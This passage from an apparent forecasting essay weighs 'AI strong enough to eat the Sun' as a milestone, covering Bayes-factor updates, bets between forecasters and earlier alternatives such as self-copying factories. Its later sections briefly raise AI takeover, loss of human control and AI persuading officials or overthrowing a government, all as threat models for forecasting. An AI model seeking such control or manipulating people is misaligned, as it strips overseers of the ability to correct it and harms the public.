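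Interpolating Skade's spring forecast gives roughly a 15% chance that Sun-eating would start by early 2029. Raising that to 50% requires a Bayes factor of about 6. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, also largely because of progress in software. His update corresponds to a Bayes factor of a little over 2, even though automated AI research is much closer to the evidence than Sun-eating is.

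The change of milestone must account for some of Skade's move. If Skade had already given the capability a 25% chance by early 2029, the required Bayes factor would be only 3. Skade also had other reasons for the new dates and didn't claim to have listed them all.

One reader doubted that the programming win was much evidence. The program AlphaZero had already shown that AI could surpass people at a particular skill, and programming is easy to train because a computer can check whether the code works. The reader thought success at writing mathematical proofs in ordinary language was stronger evidence, because someone has to judge whether the whole argument is valid. Skade replied that under the laws of probability, anyone who had not expected the win so soon had to update their beliefs somewhat.

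Skade's own conclusion that programming contests need less general intelligence than expected weakens the case for a large update. The win could have come early because AI was improving quickly or because the contest was easier for AI than people had thought. The more likely a forecaster finds the second explanation, the less the win should change their forecast of when AI will be strong enough to eat the Sun.

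### What mathematics can show about physical power

AI's new mathematical results in 2026 are stronger evidence than a contest win, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. In spring 2025, Skade forecast only a 10% chance that AI would surpass the best human mathematician within two years, with a median of seven and a half years.

In August 2026 Patel took the results as a sign that AI can improve very quickly at any work a computer can check, but objected that AI had not yet produced a new theory on the scale of group theory, a foundation of modern algebra. Greenblatt answered that AI had already found new connections and constructions, and that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in mathematics. Greenblatt expects the skills to carry over fairly well to AI research, where partial success is often easier to see. A researcher trying to halve a model's training time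 can tell when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician may not be able to tell that an unfinished proof is close to complete.

None of this directly shows that AI could design machines to take Mercury apart. A simple calculation can separate the two steps. Let *A* mean that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives by the end of 2027, and let *D* mean that AI is capable of building a Dyson swarm by early 2029. Then

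> P(*D*) = P(*A*) × P(*D* if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*D* if not *A*)

Suppose a forecaster begins with a 25% chance of *A*. If *A* happens, the forecaster gives *D* a 50% chance, and otherwise a 1 in 30 chance. This makes the initial chance of *D* 15%, as in the estimate from Skade's spring forecast. Suppose also that news about programming or mathematics affects *D* only by making *A* more likely. The Bayes factors here are invented:

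| Evidence | Bayes factor for *A* | Chance of *A* | Chance of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% | 15% |
| The programming win | 1.5 | 33% | 19% |
| The new mathematics | 3 | 50% | 27% |
| Both, treated as separate evidence | 4.5 | 60% | 31% |
| Proof that *A* will happen | No limit | 100% | 50% |

The second-to-last row probably overstates the effect, because both successes are partly evidence of the same thing, that AI learns quickly when a computer can check its work. Even with that overstatement, the chance of a Dyson-swarm capability only doubles. Under these assumptions, a forecaster would have to be certain that expert-level AI was about to arrive to reach Skade's 50%.

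A forecaster who expected physical power to follow expert-level AI almost immediately would raise their estimate of *D* much more. If P(*D* if *A*) were 90%, the same evidence from mathematics would raise the chance of *D* from 25% to 47%. How much a forecaster reacts to a proof therefore depends heavily on how long they already expected inventing and testing machines to take.

Evidence about that second step can matter as much as further success in mathematics. Suppose the new mathematics has raised the chance of *A* to 50%, and engineers then show that AI-designed factories can copy themselves much sooner than expected. If this raised P(*D* if *A*) from 50% to 80%, the chance of *D* would rise from 27% to about 42%. Without the factory result, even certainty about *A* would raise the chance of *D* only to 50%.

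## Whether extreme physical thresholds are useful to forecasters

Skade's revised forecast gave a 10% chance of Dyson-sphere-level capability by October 2026. That month has passed, and AI almost certainly didn't have the capability by then, but this is very weak evidence about whether the forecast was good. Someone who gave it a 0.1% chance would have put 99.9% on the same outcome, compared with Skade's 90%, so the evidence favours that person by a factor of only 1.11. If AI still lacks the capability in early 2029, Skade's median date, the factor will be about 2.

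People would notice if AI ate the Sun, but that might happen long after the forecasters had died. The forecast would be even harder to check if AI had the capability but never used it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar complaint about AGI in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's goal of building a nuclear weapon, which was a good milestone because the explosion was impossible to miss and affected the world immediately. They think the arrival of AGI would neither be obvious nor have immediate effects. Eating the Sun would be an obvious event with immediate effects, but the arrival of AI capable of it might not be.

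Forecasters can test a prediction about an extreme threshold before AI reaches it. Anyone who expects AI to be able to build a Dyson swarm in 2029 should also expect remarkable robots and factories before then, and other people can check those predictions. The earlier milestones therefore provide nearly all the evidence about who is right.

### Why it is hard to bet on

Vasco Grilo, a reader, offered Kokotajlo a €10,000 bet about energy use. Kokotajlo declined, partly because he expected money to be worth much less to him after the singularity, a period of runaway technological change driven by AI.

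Grilo then suggested betting on superintelligence itself. Kokotajlo would receive €10,000 if it arrived by the end of 2028 and pay €10,000 otherwise. The deadline was slightly after his median date, so by his own forecast he was more likely to win than lose. But he would have much less use for the money if he won than if he lost. If a euro after superintelligence were worth a tenth as much to him as a euro before it, he would have to be 91% sure of winning to break even.

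One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2024 Grilo agreed to give Greg Colbourn €10,000 immediately, and Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000 if AI had not killed everyone by the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo calculated that the money could otherwise have grown by about 20% over that time, so the bet was worthwhile if the chance of full repayment was at least 60%.

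A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* pointed out that Colbourn would have done better to borrow the money. The commenter guessed that a four-year loan would take about €15,000 to repay, which is roughly 11% interest a year, compared with about 21% for the bet. Colbourn would repay neither if AI killed everyone, so the loan was better however likely he thought extinction was.

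Kokotajlo gave Grilo the same reason for refusing such a bet, and Grilo eventually agreed that Kokotajlo would be better off with a loan. Kokotajlo was already acting on this reasoning by not paying off his family's student loans early. He had made several similar bets, worth about $1,000 in total, but said he had made them only to prove he was serious.

These bets therefore reveal little about how likely either person thinks the event is. Even a bettor who is nearly certain it will happen will not accept terms much worse than a bank would offer. The same problem affects bets on any milestone that would make money much less valuable, including a thousandfold rise in energy use.

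Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher and doesn't write code, has many ideas for AI experiments. He and Erdil disagreed about when AI assistants would be able to replace the engineers he would need to carry out most of them. Kokotajlo thought it would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. They agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's views if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo towards Erdil's if it didn't. No money was at stake, and they would learn the result while it could still affect what they did.

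### Whether it comes too late to guide decisions

The Sun threshold may come too late for even an accurate date to help anyone. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that humanity could realistically pass the point of no return during 2027, though it probably would not. He also reported that Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and had called for a pause in AI development. One of Taylor's readers argued that by the time the Sun went out, either someone would have built a superintelligence that shared human goals or everyone would be dead.

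People can act on a forecast long before the date it gives. Suppose a government expects AI to be able to dismantle planets by 2045. It then has a reason to start negotiating now over who may use the Sun's light, and to reach an agreement before 2045, because the first country to build a swarm of solar collectors could take most of that light.

Few of today's decisions about AI depend much on when it could become strong enough to eat the Sun. Whether to pause development, or how much to spend on preventing the theft of AI models, depends mainly on when people might lose control of AI. If that date stayed the same, moving the Sun threshold from 2040 to 2100 should hardly affect either decision.

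The two dates may be connected, though. If robots are hard to build, the Sun threshold could come late, and AI would also need human workers for longer, so people would keep more bargaining power. A government concerned about that bargaining power would learn more from a forecast of when AI could manage without human workers.

### Whether it sounds too much like science fiction

Another of Taylor's readers wrote that "within 10,000 years" and "that's just science fiction" were identical labels. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Those three expect radical change within a decade, possibly including Dyson swarms, which the statement acknowledges are "sci-fi-sounding".

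Some critics distrust this whole way of thinking. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares AGI in such writing to the universal solvent alchemists sought, because it is supposed to dissolve everything wrong with human institutions and leave only progress.

Some old predictions of this kind also failed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

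Sounding strange is only weak evidence that a forecast is wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) gives the example of early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth in COVID cases and expected a disaster. Others thought the worst outcomes unlikely but couldn't say exactly why. The essay also notes that other alarms came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. These examples show that people have to examine the reasons for a strange forecast, not that such forecasts are usually right.

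A specific number can help people check a claim. One reader responded to Taylor's limit of 10,000 years by comparing the energy needed to dismantle the Sun with the Sun's energy output. When Kokotajlo gave 2031 as his median for a thousandfold rise in energy use, a reader called such a rise within 10 to 20 years "a really wild prediction" and put its chance below 0.1%. The reader noted that the fastest doubling of world energy use so far took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and that a sizeable power station takes 5 to 10 years to build. Another reader replied that a million superintelligences might design an economy that grew much faster than any human one. The two readers disagreed about how quickly people or machines can build things, which evidence can help to settle.

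Credibility matters more when someone is trying to influence policy. Everyone who signed the joint statement supported independent audits of AI companies, stronger protection for whistleblowers and government monitoring to detect a secret intelligence explosion, even though they disagreed about Dyson swarms. Campaigners can therefore argue for these policies without mentioning thresholds such as "strong enough to eat the Sun".

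### Whether enough intelligence brings physical power

Anyone who asks when AI will be able to eat the Sun seems to assume that enough intelligence eventually makes almost any physical project possible. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies such as electricity did.

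AI Snake Oil distinguishes capability, which is how well AI can solve given problems, from power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. It argues that people decide how much power AI gets. For example, society will not let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, so AI can't fully replace medical researchers, however capable it becomes. A later post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the same writers, adds that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

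The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without a decision by their hospitals. AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models in research. The group expects this use to produce superintelligence, which could then help overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

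The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a program taught itself chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently AI learns and might not last. It also sees no reason to think that the best humans have reached the limit of ability, and compares the idea to thinking that the fastest runner has reached the speed of light.

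This is a strong argument against a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show that AI could build enormous things quickly. A doctor can start using a chatbot in minutes, whereas a mine needs machinery that someone has to make and deliver. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more obstacles in industry, especially where it needs new robots and rebuilt factories. Dismantling a planet would also produce waste heat, however well the AI learned.

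The Sun threshold avoids part of the dispute because it assumes that nobody resists, so society's refusal to give AI power wouldn't count against the capability. But AI might still need real-world experience, which is slow to gain, to become that capable. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can. They expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years, though they agree that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

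Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mainly about how technology develops in general, including how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict it. For example, when people ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they answer that such detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's view. A survey about the Sun threshold would therefore have trouble including them. If it left out people who refused to give a date, its median would come mostly from those who already accepted that AI might reach the threshold.

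### What the threshold does well

Outsiders could judge the loss of half the Sun more easily than most AI milestones, but they would have no simple way to tell whether AI was capable of causing it.

The threshold also can't be confused with a higher test score. According to the joint statement, by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat the best humans on every benchmark that leading companies used to present their models in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could do so and still be unable to replace a software engineer, since companies can improve benchmark results without making AI more useful. The bare capability is also defined without reference to test scores, but forecasts of when AI will reach it can still depend partly on them, as when Skade moved the date after a programming contest.

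Finally, answering the question requires people to say what they think superintelligence could do. For example, some animal welfare campaigners expect advanced AI to perfect cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, while the farming lobby keeps getting it banned. That could happen if AI mainly sped up laboratory research, but it is much harder to imagine if AI could also take Mercury apart, because today's lobbies and laws might not survive that. Asking the campaigners about the Sun would show which kind of AI they had in mind.

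The capability and the event both have this last advantage, and neither needs a date to provide it. For example, Patel's question about a Dyson sphere led Christiano to separate doing human jobs from building the sphere, and to notice that his probabilities were inconsistent.

### Earlier milestones that could replace it

Taylor suggested looking for other material thresholds that mark earlier stages of AI, but didn't name any. One possibility is a group of factories that can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials within a year, without human workers. This would test the kind of growth a Dyson swarm needs, and visitors could check the result by counting the factories.

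Narayanan and Kapoor also want thresholds, but nearer and narrower ones. AI as Normal Technology describes their plan to turn a project that compares AI agents into a warning system that would identify when agents become capable enough to have major effects in particular fields. They consider reaching such thresholds necessary for those effects but not always sufficient.

Energy milestones can also come earlier, such as world energy use doubling within five years, which would be more than three times as fast as the fastest doubling on record. If the first two doublings took as long as in Binder's model of the transition and each later one took a year, the first doubling would come 10 years before a thousandfold rise.

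The ratings in this table are judgements. "Lead time" means how much warning the milestone would give while people could still change course. The last column shows how much the forecast depends on AI turning intelligence into physical or political power.

| Milestone | Clarity | Observability | Lead time | Dependence on disputed assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to eat the Sun | Fair, if the forecaster states the resources and time limit | Poor | Poor | High |
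| Half the Sun gone | Good | Good | None | High |
| Energy use 1,000 times today's | Good | Good | Poor | High |
| Energy use doubles within five years | Good | Good | Fair if takeoff is slow, otherwise poor | Low |
| Factories copy themselves within a year without people | Fair, as they may import a few parts | Good | Fair if takeoff is slow, otherwise poor | Medium |
| AI production can continue without people | Fair, if the forecaster states for how long | Poor, unless companies try it | Fair | Medium |
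| AI able to overthrow a particular government | Poor | Poor | Little or none | High |

The self-copying factories are especially useful for finding out which forecaster is right. Suppose someone who expects an industrial explosion gives them a 60% chance of appearing by 2035, and a sceptic gives them 5%. Their appearance by then would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 12, and their absence would favour the sceptic by a factor of about 2.4. Either result would be much stronger evidence about who is right than the fact that the Sun had not been eaten.

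Physical milestones may come too late to serve as warnings, however. If Kokotajlo is right about when energy use will take off, AI might already be in control before anything unusual appeared in energy statistics. AI production without people might give more warning, because companies could try removing the staff from a few sites while people still ran the rest.

The ability to overthrow a government is the threshold closest to what many people fear, so forecasting it matters a great deal to decisions today. But by the time AI reaches it, it may be too late to respond. Forecasters would do better to watch for the skills AI would need to get there, such as persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, while the AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best human persuaders should be the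 limit. Researchers could test this by comparing AI with trained people in experiments, long before AI could overthrow a government.
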